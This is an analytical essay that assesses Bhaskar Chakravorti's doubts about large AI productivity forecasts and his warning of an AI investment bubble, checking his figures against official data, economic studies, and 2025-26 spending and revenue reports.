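# Bhaskar Chakravorti on AI productivity claims and the AI investment bubble

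## Chakravorti and the productivity paradox of the computer age

Bhaskar Chakravorti is an economist and the dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School. Since June 2023 he has argued that people put too much trust in forecasts of large productivity gains from generative AI. He has also warned of a financial crash, explicitly by October 2025, when he wrote in *How to Make AI More Useful* (Chakravorti, 2025) that "Big AI seems poised for a crash". Big AI is his name for the costly pursuit of ever more powerful general models.

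According to his official biography, The Fletcher School's *Bhaskar Chakravorti*, Chakravorti earned a doctorate in economics at the University of Rochester and worked as a game theorist at Bellcore, a telephone research company that grew out of Bell Labs. He was later a partner at two consultancies, Monitor Group and McKinsey, and taught at Harvard Business School. He now doubts McKinsey's AI forecast, among others. At Fletcher he chairs Digital Planet, a research programme on how digital technologies affect lives and livelihoods in 125 countries.

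Chakravorti's doubts about the AI productivity forecasts start with what happened to the American economy when computers entered the workplace.

### The terms

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. In an example from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles the official US figures, output rises by 3% and hours worked rise by 2%, so labour productivity grows by 1%. Over long periods, labour productivity growth limits how fast wages and living standards can rise without people working more.

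A company can raise its output per hour just by buying more machines. Total factor productivity (TFP), which older sources call multifactor productivity, strips that effect out. It is the part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain. Figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) show the subtraction: between 2019 and 2025 the output of private businesses outside farming grew by 2.7% a year and their combined inputs by 1.6%, which after rounding left TFP growth of 1.0%. The two measures fit together like this:

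growth in labour productivity = growth in TFP + contribution of capital per hour + contribution of workers' skills and experience

In 1960–73, for instance, labour productivity grew by 3.0% a year, of which TFP accounted for 2.0 percentage points, capital 0.9 and skills 0.1. Economists usually treat TFP as a rough measure of innovation, but it is a remainder, so it includes anything that nobody measured. The Bureau of Labor Statistics compares it to dark matter, whose extent cosmologists can measure without knowing what it is made of.

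Capital spending is money spent on lasting assets, such as a cloud company's new data centre, but not on running costs, such as the centre's electricity. A bubble is a period in which asset prices rise far above what the assets' future earnings can justify, as the prices of many internet shares did in the late 1990s. The crash is the sharp fall in prices and investment that ends the bubble.

### The record, checked

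Chakravorti (2023), in *How will AI change work?*, writes that US labour productivity grew by about 3% a year for fifty years from 1920, and wages rose with it. Growth then slowed in the 1970s and 1980s, just as computers and other early digital technologies were spreading. Economists call this the productivity paradox. Its best-known statement is an offhand line in Solow's (1987) book review, *We’d better watch out*: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Robert Solow, an economist at MIT, won the Nobel prize later that year, largely for his work on economic growth.

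The figure for the good years holds up. In *Perspectives on The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, Northwestern University economist Robert Gordon (2016) puts growth at 2.82% a year for 1920–1970 and 1.62% for 1970–2014. Gordon is a leading historian of the American slowdown and is pessimistic about how much computers did to reverse it.

The productivity slowdown was worst from 1973 to 1981, when, on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures, labour productivity grew by 1.1% a year and TFP did not grow at all. This was before most offices had a personal computer; IBM launched its first in August 1981. As the machines spread, from 1981 to 1997, labour productivity growth recovered a little, to 1.7% a year. It is therefore hard to blame computers for the slump, but it is puzzling that they did so little to end it. Triplett (1998), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, separated these questions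 and quoted the economist Zvi Griliches, who thought the slowdown was "a problem, but not a computer problem" and wanted to know what had happened to science and inventiveness.

Chakravorti writes that productivity growth then doubled, from 1.5% a year in the first half of the 1990s to 3% in the second half. The rates calculated from the official index in FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2025), a table published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, are 1.6% and 2.8%. That is a rise of nearly three-quarters, which is less than a doubling but large enough to support his point.

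His description of the surge as "short-lived" is more open to challenge. The same index grew by 3.2% a year between 2000 and 2005, faster than in the late 1990s, with its largest gain in 2002. Productivity therefore grew fastest after the dot-com bubble burst in 2000, and the new slump began only in the middle of the decade, as Chakravorti also says.

He gives a low point of 0.4% a year for 2010–14, but the official index shows 0.6%. For the decade as a whole, Gordon and Sayed (2024) found growth of 1.1% a year, the slowest in recorded US history and less than half the average since 1950. They also found that much of this slowdown was a delayed effect of the financial crisis. Companies cut staff hard in the recession, which pushed output per hour up in 2009 and 2010, and then slowly rehired, which held it down for years afterwards. They calculate that growth in 2010–19 would have been 1.9%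 without that effect. The slump is therefore much weaker evidence about digital technology than it appears from the growth figure alone.

| Period | Chakravorti's figure, per year | Comparison figure, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1920–1970 | about 3% | 2.82% (Gordon) |
| 1970s and 1980s | "slowed" | 1.1% in 1973–81, 1.7% in 1981–97 (Bureau of Labor Statistics) |
| 1990–1995 | 1.5% | 1.6% (FRED) |
| 1995–2000 | 3% | 2.8% (FRED) |
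| 2000–2005 | none given | 3.2% (FRED) |
| 2010–2014 | 0.4% | 0.6% (FRED) |
| 2010–2019 | "slump" | 1.1% (Gordon and Sayed) |

The discrepancies in Chakravorti's numbers are small and don't change the overall pattern, in which productivity growth was fast for half a century, slumped, surged and slumped again.

### Three explanations

Economists offered three kinds of answer to Solow's remark, and Chakravorti reports all of them.

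Some sceptics argued that computers mattered less than earlier inventions. Chakravorti says they complained that people wasted time on social media and online shopping, but this can apply only to the later slump, because people did not use social media in 1987. The sceptics' better argument is Gordon's historical one. He holds that electricity and the internal combustion engine changed nearly everything people did, at home and at work, whereas the advances since 1970 went mostly into entertainment, communication and information handling. Food, clothing, housing and transport changed much less. His main evidence is that TFP grew almost three times as fast in 1920–1970 as in the decades before or after, while the contributions of education and capital stayed roughly the same.

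A more modest version of this answer is that there were too few computers to add much to growth. In standard growth accounting, an input's contribution to output growth is its share of total costs multiplied by its own rate of growth. Something that makes up 1% of costs and grows by 20% a year adds only 0.2 percentage points. By Triplett's account, computers still made up about 2% or less of the capital stock, and estimates of their contribution were around 0.2 points. When Oliner and Sichel (1994), in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*, assumed that computers earned far better returns than other equipment, the figure rose only to 0.3 or 0.4. On this view there was never much of a paradox. But the argument holds only while the share is small, and in the late 1990s American companies nearly doubled the pace of their investment in information technology.

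The optimists answered that the gains needed time. They pointed to the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David compared to the spread of computers in a 1990 paper. In a steam-powered factory, belts from one large engine drove every machine, so owners stacked the floors around the engine and arranged the work to suit the belts. Replacing the engine with a large electric motor changed little. The benefit came when owners gave each machine its own motor and laid out the factory to suit the flow of work, which often required a new building. Devine (1983) found that steam still supplied around 80% of the capacity to drive machinery at the turn of the century, and that electric motors reached 78% only in 1929, some 45 years after their first use in a factory. Manufacturing productivity began to grow rapidly after the First World War, once the new layouts had spread.

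Economists call inventions of this sort general-purpose technologies. They pay off through further changes. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Unpacking the AI-Productivity Paradox* lists redesigned factories, interstate highways, new business processes and new skills among them. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (July 1999), David and Wright saw signs of a coming phase of faster TFP growth. The surge had already begun, but they were right that it would continue. TFP growth averaged 1.7% a year in 1997–2005, up from 0.7% in the previous sixteen years. But the argument sets no deadline, so its supporters can always respond to a bad decade by saying that the gains need a few more years.

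The remaining answer was that the gains existed but the statistics missed them. Banks and insurers were among the heaviest users of computers, and their output is hard to define. If a cash machine lets a customer withdraw money at midnight, the customer is better off, but official output figures barely reflect it. This is surely true, but it can explain a slowdown only if the errors grew over time, and Gordon argues that they shrank. The statistics of the early twentieth century left out the value of clean running water and of a fall in infant mortality from 22% in 1890 to under 1% after 1950, and the consumer price index did not cover cars until the mid-1930s. If he is right, correcting the whole record would make the years since 1970 look worse compared with earlier decades.

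The three answers are compatible, because a new technology can start small, depend on other changes that haven't happened yet and deliver benefits that statisticians fail to count, all in the same decade. Economists disagreed about how much weight to give each answer and whether large gains were still to come.

### Why the late-1990s surge did not settle the dispute

For a few years the optimists seemed to have been right. Investment in information technology and productivity growth had both jumped at the same time, and many economists concluded that the investment had caused the growth.

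The most detailed challenge came from the McKinsey Global Institute's *US Productivity Growth 1995-2000* (2001), a year-long study whose advisory committee Solow chaired. Its researchers divided the economy into 59 sectors and found that six explained nearly all of the acceleration: retail, wholesale, securities trading, telecommunications, semiconductors and computer manufacturing. The other 53 sectors accounted for most of the increase in information technology use, but as a group their productivity grew only 0.3% a year.

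The case studies suggest why. Wal-Mart drove productivity growth in general merchandise retailing. In 1987 it had 9% of the market and was 40% more productive than its competitors; by the mid-1990s it had 27% and was 48% more productive. Its rivals copied it to survive and raised their own productivity by 28% between 1995 and 1999. They copied technology, such as wireless barcode scanning and the electronic exchange of orders, but also its very large shops and well-run warehouses. Online shopping was too small to matter. Retail banks bought an average of two personal computers per employee between 1995 and 1999, but their productivity growth slowed.

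Part of the surge also came from the boom itself. McKinsey Global Institute attributed half of the productivity jump in the securities industry to the soaring stock market, which gave the same staff more trades, share offerings and mergers to handle. Nearly half of the jump in general merchandise retailing came from newly confident shoppers choosing more expensive goods.

This evidence counts against the claim that computers raise productivity wherever companies install them, but it weakens the time-lag argument much less than it first seems to. The study found that technology was often necessary for the gains but not sufficient, and that companies benefited when they changed how they worked at the same time. David had said much the same of electric motors. An optimist could see the six sectors as early adopters that the rest of the economy would follow.

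The rest of the economy did not follow, or did so only briefly. McKinsey Global Institute expected productivity growth to stay above its 1972–95 rate of 1.4% but probably below the 2.5% it had measured for 1995–2000. Growth instead sped up until about 2005, then fell to an average of 1.4% for the next thirteen years, the same as its rate before the surge. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about two-thirds of that fall to TFP and most of the remainder to slower growth in capital per worker.

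The two camps explain the slowdown differently. Gordon sees the decade from 1994 to 2004 as a one-time rise in productivity, when offices replaced paper, filing cabinets and card catalogues with software and flat screens. In 2016 he forecast productivity growth of 1.2% a year for 2015–2040. That looks too gloomy so far, because the index in the FRED table rose by about 1.9% a year from 2015 to 2024. But the index covers only private business outside farming, where productivity tends to grow faster than in the whole economy, which Gordon was forecasting. Optimists reply that the next general-purpose technology had yet to mature. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that by 2018 the slowdown had cost a cumulative $10.9 trillion in lost output, or $95,000 per worker, and conceded that economists still could not fully explain it.

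Chakravorti does not choose between the explanations and writes that the surge ended as mysteriously as it began. He emphasizes how often the experts were surprised, and he considers the AI forecasts of 2023 in light of that record.

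## His case against the large productivity forecasts

Two forecasts in particular made Chakravorti suspicious in June 2023. Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs predicted that generative AI alone would raise productivity by 1.5% a year and could affect 300 million jobs worldwide. The consultancy McKinsey predicted a boost of $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. Hazan (2026) notes in *Does AI Really Boost Productivity?*, a review of the evidence, that this was the top of a range that started at $2.6 trillion. McKinsey also thought that generative AI and other automation together could lift productivity growth to as much as 3.3% a year by 2040.

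### The 2023 argument

Chakravorti's main premise is that experts have a poor record of forecasting how technology changes work. In the 2010s they expected a lot from self-driving cars, automated checkouts and even pizza-making robots. During the pandemic, companies switched to remote work and automated quickly, and output per hour worldwide grew at a record rate. The technology investment boom collapsed soon afterwards, and the excitement about pizza robots and the metaverse ended too. Generative AI itself arrived "with little warning".

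One of Chakravorti's examples, a forecast from the last decade that AI and automation would push productivity growth above 2% a year within ten years, no longer supports his case. Davenport (2026), in *Ten Reasons Why We Won't See Productivity Improvements from GenAI*, uses official figures to put US productivity growth over the past seven years at 2.1% a year. The forecast number was about right, though AI may have had little to do with it. Forecasters have also been too pessimistic, as Gordon apparently was in 2016. Errors in both directions are a reason to widen the range of plausible outcomes, but not to lower the central estimate.

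His other premise is that a technology's effects depend on how society reacts to it and what it costs. He pointed to growing alarm about AI's most severe risks and to its "astronomical" computing and environmental costs. Either could slow adoption and so reduce the productivity gains, but he did not estimate by how much.

Chakravorti accepted that AI could make people more productive in specific jobs, citing a study in which customer service staff became 14% more productive with an AI assistant. He also warned that "jobs affected" does not mean jobs lost, because AI might help those workers or move them into new jobs. He concluded that people give the big numbers "greater credibility than warranted". He recommended using such forecasts to imagine plausible scenarios, then watching for early signs of which one is coming true. This claim is defensible but modest, since someone could accept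 all of it and still think Goldman's 1.5% is the most likely single figure.

### Acemoglu's low forecast

In 2024, Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel prize in economics later that year, forecast that AI would raise US total factor productivity by only 0.66% in total over ten years, and GDP by about 1% (Acemoglu, 2024, *Markets have overestimated AI-driven productivity gains, says MIT economist*).

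He gets there with a result called Hulten's theorem, which he explained in Project Syndicate. The gain in TFP is the share of tasks that AI takes over, multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. He estimates that AI can meaningfully affect 4.6% of tasks in the US economy within the decade, with an average gain of 14%:

4.6% × 14% = 0.64%

The small difference from 0.66% is due to rounding. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* breaks the calculation into four inputs. AI could do tasks worth 20% of GDP, but companies would find it profitable to automate only 23% of them, which gives the 4.6%. They would save 27% of the labour cost of those tasks, and labour accounts for 53.5% of the value produced, which gives the 14%. The 27% is midway between the 14% gain in the customer service study that Chakravorti cites and a 40% time saving in an experiment on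 writing tasks. The 14% in this calculation is therefore partly derived from the customer service figure, but is a different number.

Goldman's 1.5% a year compounds to about 16% over ten years, or 24 times Acemoglu's figure, but part of that gap arises because Goldman was forecasting labour productivity, which also rises when companies add capital. Their GDP forecasts are closer, with Acemoglu expecting an increase of about 1% for the United States and Goldman 7% for the world. Most of the remaining gap comes from how much work each thinks AI will take over. Goldman's economists thought AI could take over a quarter to a half of the work people do now. Acemoglu rules out most physical work, such as construction, and jobs built on social contact, such as psychiatry, and he expects slow progress in many others.

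Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula in 2024 and got a gain ten times as large.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could do, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of value added | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

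No single input differs by more than a factor of three, but the differences multiply. A 2026 paper by Anton Korinek and four co-authors uses a similar formula for three scenarios, with gains ranging from 0.7% to 13.4% over only six years. The formula shows what people disagree about, but it can't be used to determine who is right. This fits Chakravorti's case for uncertainty better than Acemoglu's precise figure.

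*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), which reports experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers, uses Acemoglu's framework to estimate a gain of about 20% over ten years. But the calculation leaves out his estimate that only 23% of the tasks AI can do will be worth automating, so it includes all of them. It also uses a projected 175% rise in productivity in place of a cost saving. A 175% rise means working 2.75 times as fast, which saves 64% of the time. Correcting both errors reduces the estimate to about 1.7%. That is still two and a half times Acemoglu's figure, and it may be too low, because better models would presumably make more tasks worth automating.

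Acemoglu does not seem to have raised his estimate. In May 2026 Hazan reported it as about 0.53% over ten years, within the 0.5% to 0.6% range Acemoglu published in 2024. In a July essay that the Chinese site Huxiu (2026) republished in translation, he expected AI to replace less than 5% of work in ten years.

He conceded in 2024 that models might soon do far more than he assumed, or might transform science. His formula counts savings on existing tasks, so it would miss most of the gains from faster research. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) consider this possibility in *Generative AI at the Crossroads* by comparing AI with older inventions. The light bulb stopped adding to productivity growth once every workplace had one, while the microscope kept bringing benefits because it made research itself more efficient. They find signs that generative AI resembles the microscope, as well as the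 electric dynamo, which led to many further inventions. But they think it is too early to say whether the effect will be large enough to raise national productivity growth.

### Late gains or no gains

The main objection to drawing conclusions from weak productivity figures is that the gains may come later. Suppose ten people in a company of 100 spend a year retraining colleagues and redesigning work around AI. Statisticians count their hours but not the value of what they build, so measured output per hour falls by 10%. When the new arrangements start to work, output and measured productivity rise. Across a whole economy, measured productivity dips and then climbs, a pattern that Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve.

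MIT Sloan Management Review published an early version of the argument that the slowdown of the 2010s "says nothing about future productivity growth". Chakravorti similarly considers the past a poor guide, but the argument's proponents took this as grounds for optimism.

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, thinks the J-curve is incomplete. According to Hazan, Frey argues that time and investment are not enough if regulation, weak competition or bad research incentives stop the gains from spreading. The productivity surge from computers lasted barely a decade and mostly bypassed countries outside the United States. In *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey, 2026), he writes that it would be fortunate if AI did even that well.

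National productivity figures look the same for years whether gains are delayed or absent, so the evidence to distinguish the two has to come from companies. If the J-curve is right and gains are only delayed, companies should be spending heavily on training and reorganisation now, and those that started early should already be pulling ahead of similar companies that did not. If early adopters have finished reorganising and still produce no more per hour, delay is a poor explanation for the lack of gains.

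### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

The evidence is strongest for individual tasks. Chakravorti's 14% figure comes from a study published in its final form in 2025. Brynjolfsson and two colleagues followed 5,172 customer support agents at a large software company as it gradually gave them an AI assistant. With the assistant, agents resolved 14% more problems per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents improved by 35%, while the most experienced gained little or nothing.

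In another experiment that Hazan describes, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked with or without GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. On tasks that suited the model, consultants who used it completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. On a task chosen to be beyond the model's abilities, they were 19% less likely to reach a correct answer. Current models are far better, so these figures probably understate how much AI can now help with the same tasks. But the researchers chose the tasks, and most jobs include many others.

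Surveys of companies have found much smaller gains. In a study published by the National Bureau of Economic Research in February 2026, more than 80% of about 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia reported no change in productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the previous three years. In a talk that month, the economist Nick Bloom put the share at 91%, based on executive surveys (Princeton, 2026). On average, those executives thought AI had raised sales by 0.24% in total over three years, and they expected it to raise sales by 2.25% over the next three.

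These are executives' impressions, and few companies measure the effect of AI carefully. But the answers are private, so nobody gains by exaggerating, and the executives' sales forecasts have tended to be accurate. Their expectation of 2.25% also sets a deadline for the gains, which the J-curve does not. If they report another 0.24% in early 2029, the argument that the gains are only delayed will be much weaker.

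The official US figures are harder to interpret because the result depends on the baseline. The 2.1% annual growth that Davenport reports for the past seven years equals the average since 1947, which suggests nothing unusual has happened. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis instead compared the period since ChatGPT's release with the slower years of 2015–2019, and found productivity 1.9 percentage points above that trend after about two and a half years, or roughly 0.7 points a year. Nobody has shown that AI caused all of this gain, but if it did, the gain would be about half the boost Goldman forecast.

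Productivity figures for a single quarter are little help because they vary so much. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 1.8% in the last quarter of 2025 and by 0.3% in the first quarter of 2026. Frey prefers a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of companies working their staff and machines harder. By his account, it grew by only 0.2% over the year to the end of 2025. Other economists do see some evidence of an effect from AI. Hazan cites a growth-accounting study that attributes half of US labour productivity growth in 2017–2024 to software and AI. But most of that period came before ChatGPT, so the study is weak evidence about generative AI.

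A boost as large as Goldman's forecast, sustained for several years, should show up in the official figures, but it hasn't yet. Acemoglu's forecast is equivalent to 0.07 percentage points a year, too little to detect among swings of this size. The data therefore count against the claim that a large boom has already begun, but they can't confirm that the eventual gain will be small.

### Why better models do not mean more output

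The productivity figures look odd given how fast AI models are improving. METR, an organisation that evaluates the models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of task they can handle is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures length by how long a skilled person would need, and counts a model as able to handle a task if it succeeds half the time. In March 2025, models could handle tasks of about an hour. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models can now handle tasks of up to 27 hours.

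But these are largely software tasks, and someone still has to check the work of a model that succeeds half the time. More importantly, most jobs contain steps that AI does not speed up. If AI can help with 30% of a job and doubles the speed of that part, the whole job takes 15% less time, and even an infinitely fast model would save only 30%.

Varun (2026), in *What are the barriers to productivity growth at tech companies?*, finds that AI helps less when a task depends more on other people. He gives an example from his own work as a data scientist. AI can quickly work out why two database queries give different results, but that is one step in moving a dashboard to a new data system. The move also requires meetings with engineers, a colleague's review and perhaps a fix from another team.

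Companies can also lose some of the time that AI saves. A 2026 study by the software company Workday found that checking and correcting AI output took up 37–40% of the time workers saved by using it. As Davenport points out, an employee who saves an hour a day may use it for more work or to watch football. Productivity rises only if the company produces more in the same hours, or the same amount in fewer.

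METR's finding is still relevant, because Acemoglu's 4.6% figure depends partly on what AI can do, and he said rapid progress could prove him wrong. Such progress would do less to undermine Chakravorti's argument for uncertainty, because he never set an upper limit.

### Is he consistent about jobs?

In March 2026 Chakravorti, Filipovic and Adisa published a large forecast of their own, the American AI Jobs Risk Index. Digital Planet's *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?* projects that AI puts 9.3 million US jobs at risk over the next two to five years, with a range of 2.7 million to 19.5 million. The central figure is about 6% of the 151 million jobs they analysed. The largest projected losses, above 50%, are for writers and computer programmers.

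Digital Planet's researchers start with records of what people use Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot for. They compare these with how often workers perform each kind of task, which gives a relative score for how far AI is automating it. To turn the scores into percentages, they assume that AI already automates 25% of the most vulnerable tasks. They then move every task forward along an S-shaped curve, on which automation starts slowly, speeds up and levels off.

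To turn estimates about tasks into estimates about jobs, they estimate how much work each occupation would lose and how the expertise it requires would change. They then apply a formula that David Autor and Neil Thompson fitted to past changes in US employment, and reduce the projected losses in physical jobs.

The forecast depends heavily on how far the researchers move each task along the curve. In the central scenario they move it five units, which takes a task that is 1% automated today to 60%. Moving it three units would take it to only 17%. They also acknowledge that a unit does not correspond to any fixed number of years, so the method gives little support for the "two to five years" in the headline.

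The caution Chakravorti urged in 2023 about eye-catching numbers therefore applies to the Index. His team answers one of his old complaints by estimating jobs lost instead of jobs affected, and it publishes a wide range. But it deliberately leaves out new jobs that AI might create, for lack of good evidence, so 9.3 million is not a net figure. The team also describes its result as broadly consistent with Goldman Sachs's forecast that AI will displace 6–7% of workers. Chakravorti's tone has changed too. In The Fletcher School's *Fletcher's Digital Planet launches American AI Jobs Risk Index*, he says the question is "no longer whether AI will displace significant numbers of workers", but where and how fast. His model assumes that displacement, so it can't settle whether it will happen.

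Chakravorti doubts large productivity gains but expects large job losses. Both can be true, because AI may be only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces. If a company has 100 service agents who cost $50,000 each, and it replaces 20 of them with software that costs $45,000 per job, a fifth of the jobs disappear but the company's costs fall by only 2%. If the 20 agents then find less productive work elsewhere, output per hour in the whole economy may hardly change. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises the theory behind this, from Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which holds that automation displaces workers and raises productivity, but that the two effects can differ greatly in size.

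The Index's explanation is harder to reconcile with his doubts. Digital Planet argues that AI makes workers more efficient, so companies can produce as much with fewer new hires. If the economy produced the same output with 6% fewer workers, output per worker would rise by about 6.4%. Over two to five years, that is 1.2% to 3.1% a year, close to Goldman's forecast or well above it. Productivity could grow less than this if many displaced workers moved to less productive jobs or if total output fell, but the Index does not model where displaced workers go.

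### The nuclear comparison

That same month, in a *Foreign Policy* essay, Chakravorti (2026) argued against reflexively comparing AI with the Industrial Revolution or electrification. He prefers a comparison with nuclear weapons because he sees similar systemic risks and a similar need for coordination. He also thinks the early years of both technologies were marked by brinkmanship, market speculation and inadequate institutions.

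Electrification is the optimists' favourite precedent for productivity gains that arrive late, so rejecting it would weaken their case. But Chakravorti compares AI to nuclear weapons instead, and that comparison is about danger and how to govern it. Ordinary companies could never buy nuclear weapons to change how they work, so the history of those weapons doesn't show whether AI's productivity gains will be large, late or absent. Of the parallels he draws, market speculation is the most directly relevant to the economy.

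## His warning that AI spending has outrun revenue

Chakravorti began to warn of a crash more than two years after he first questioned the productivity forecasts. In a 2024 talk listed in Digital Planet's *Perspectives*, he asked whether AI was a non-starter caught in a "global hype cycle", but he examined both sides of the question. The title of his June 2025 interview on The Fletcher Forum Podcast, *The Coming Mean Reversion on AI*, suggests a fall, since mean reversion is the tendency of extreme values to return towards the average. But the episode's description covers only uses of AI and the future of work.

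Chakravorti made the warning explicit in the *Foreign Policy* article *How to Make AI More Useful* on 27 October 2025. He expected spending on Big AI to reach nearly $3 trillion by 2029 and called it "a pursuit of power without purpose". A second article followed on 5 December. According to IBGC's *An AI Bust May Not Be All Bad News* (2025), a summary from his institute at Fletcher, 2025 was the year of AI's "accelerated standstill", in which companies' use of AI stopped growing while the businesses building it spent faster than ever.

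Competition helps to explain why AI companies kept spending. Digital Planet summarises Chakravorti's view of it as a "treadmill of continuous acceleration" that no competitor can easily leave. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has described the same pressure. *Policymakers Have to Prepare Now for When the AI Bubble Bursts* (MacCarthy, 2025) quotes him as saying that a company that builds for superintelligence in five years will be "out of position" if it is possible in three. On that reasoning, building too much is a smaller mistake than building too late, so weak returns may not slow the spending until the money runs out.

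The summaries give no date or size for the crash, and Chakravorti has since hedged. In June 2026, in *The short seller's argument nobody on the coming mega IPO roadshow wants* (Chakravorti, 2026), he listed reasons to doubt the coming AI share offerings, then added, "None of this means the mega-IPOs will be a bust." Readers can't score his warning as they would a dated forecast, but they can more easily check its premises.

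### The "accelerated standstill"

The phrase combines four claims about 2025: business use of AI had stagnated or fallen, returns had yet to appear, AI-related shares had lagged the S&P 500 index of large US companies, and investment was accelerating at a record pace.

The claim about business use was roughly right that autumn. ARPU's *The AI Handholding Economy* cites an estimate by *The Economist*, based on US Census Bureau data, that the share of Americans using AI at large companies slipped from 12% to 11% in October. A one-point drop is better evidence of a plateau than of a decline. Other surveys give much higher figures because their questions are easier to answer yes to. In a McKinsey survey reported by Fortune (2025), 71% of companies used generative AI in at least one part of the business.

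Figures from 2026 are hard to reconcile with the plateau. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* puts Anthropic's revenue in May at a "run-rate" of $47 billion, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year. That is more than twice MacCarthy's highest estimate of OpenAI's revenue six months earlier. Anthropic's biggest customers are companies. Ruchir Sharma, an investor who believes AI is a bubble, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026 that about 30% of Americans now use AI. In the Chinese translation published by Huxiu, he says this is five times the uptake of smartphones, the internet or electricity at the same stage.

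The claim about missing returns has held up better. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that the consultancy Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and concluded that "the value didn't arrive". Bain's figure is milder than that conclusion, since 40% of the companies reported cost savings below 10%, some of which could still be useful. Goldman Sachs' economists made the big productivity forecast, but its analysts found in *Will the Corporate Investment in AI Pay Off?* (2026) that chip makers had record profits while most other companies in the AI business had yet to make money from it. They called this unsustainable.

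FCLTGlobal uses a version of the J-curve argument to oppose judging AI by six months of returns. It may be right about AI's eventual value, but that doesn't help a company whose debts fall due first. The economist Torsten Slok made this point to Fortune (2026) in July, saying that gains outside the technology sector may well come, but later than share prices imply, and that the bubble may burst in the meantime.

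The claim about share prices is the hardest to check, because IBGC does not list the "AI-beneficiary" shares it counted. The term could cover companies that build AI or companies that investors expect to gain from using it. In October, Fortune (2025) quoted Michael Cembalest of JP Morgan Asset Management, who calculated that AI-related shares had produced 75% of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's launch. That figure covers almost three years, so the shares could still have done poorly in 2025.

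If AI shares did lag, the largest ones soon recovered. Sharma writes that the ten most valuable companies in the index, all major players in AI, made up nearly 40% of its value and produced about half of its gains in 2026. If so, they rose roughly one and a half times as fast as the rest.

Nobody disputes that investment accelerated. Most of the money went into data centres and chips, although IBGC says it went into research and development. MIT Sloan reports that capital spending on AI infrastructure reached $400 billion in 2025 and that forecasters expected $500 billion to $600 billion in 2026. Companies' plans soon exceeded that. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, October 2026) gives 2026 plans of about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta, which together come to as much as $740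 billion. The same four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

The "standstill" part of the phrase described a few months of 2025 fairly well but fit the 2026 adoption figures poorly, and "accelerated" turned out to be an understatement.

### Why companies hold back

Chakravorti had already offered a reason for slow adoption in May 2024, in *AI's Trust Problem* (2024), for Harvard Business Review. He listed twelve risks, including invented answers, bias, security, job losses and environmental damage. He argued that together they create a "trust gap", which closes only when someone is willing to give a machine a job that a qualified person would otherwise do. Price (2024), in *Harvard Business Review Article*, reproduces his example of radiologists, who hesitate to use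 AI on medical images when they can't see how it reached its decision. He expected the gap to be permanent, even as the risks shrank.

A December 2025 survey is consistent with this. Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *HBR* that only 6% of companies fully trusted AI agents to run their core business processes unsupervised. But a company without that level of trust can still use AI all day to write code and draft contracts, as long as a person approves the results. Distrust therefore better explains why companies keep AI away from their most valuable processes than why they would not buy it at all.

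Cost is another reason. In June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called corporate complaints about AI's cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far", Axios reported. Chakravorti's remedy for distrust would add slightly to that cost, because he wants companies to train people and put them in charge of AI tools, and companies would have to pay those people.

If the trust gap is permanent, some of the revenue investors are waiting for will never arrive.

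### How much revenue would be enough?

JP Morgan has estimated what the build-out must earn. MacCarthy reports its figure: a $5 trillion investment in AI infrastructure needs $650 billion of revenue a year, indefinitely, to give investors a 10% return. Dividing one by the other gives 13 cents of yearly revenue for every dollar invested. Applied to Chakravorti's figure of nearly $3 trillion by 2029:

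$3 trillion × 0.13 = $390 billion a year

Anthropic's $47 billion run-rate is 12% of the $390 billion. Adding the $20 billion that MacCarthy gave for OpenAI in November 2025 raises the share to 17%, though OpenAI's figure is a year old. Current revenue is far too small, but the spending is meant to pay off later. Reuters reported in August that Anthropic projects revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028, and Dujmovic cites the same figure in *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. That would be about half of the $390 billion from one company. Anthropic's revenue would have to double roughly every year to reach it.

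The sum leaves out what Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon earn from AI, and what Meta gains if AI helps it sell more advertising. But adding the cloud companies' AI sales would count some money twice, because Anthropic and OpenAI pay for computing out of their revenue.

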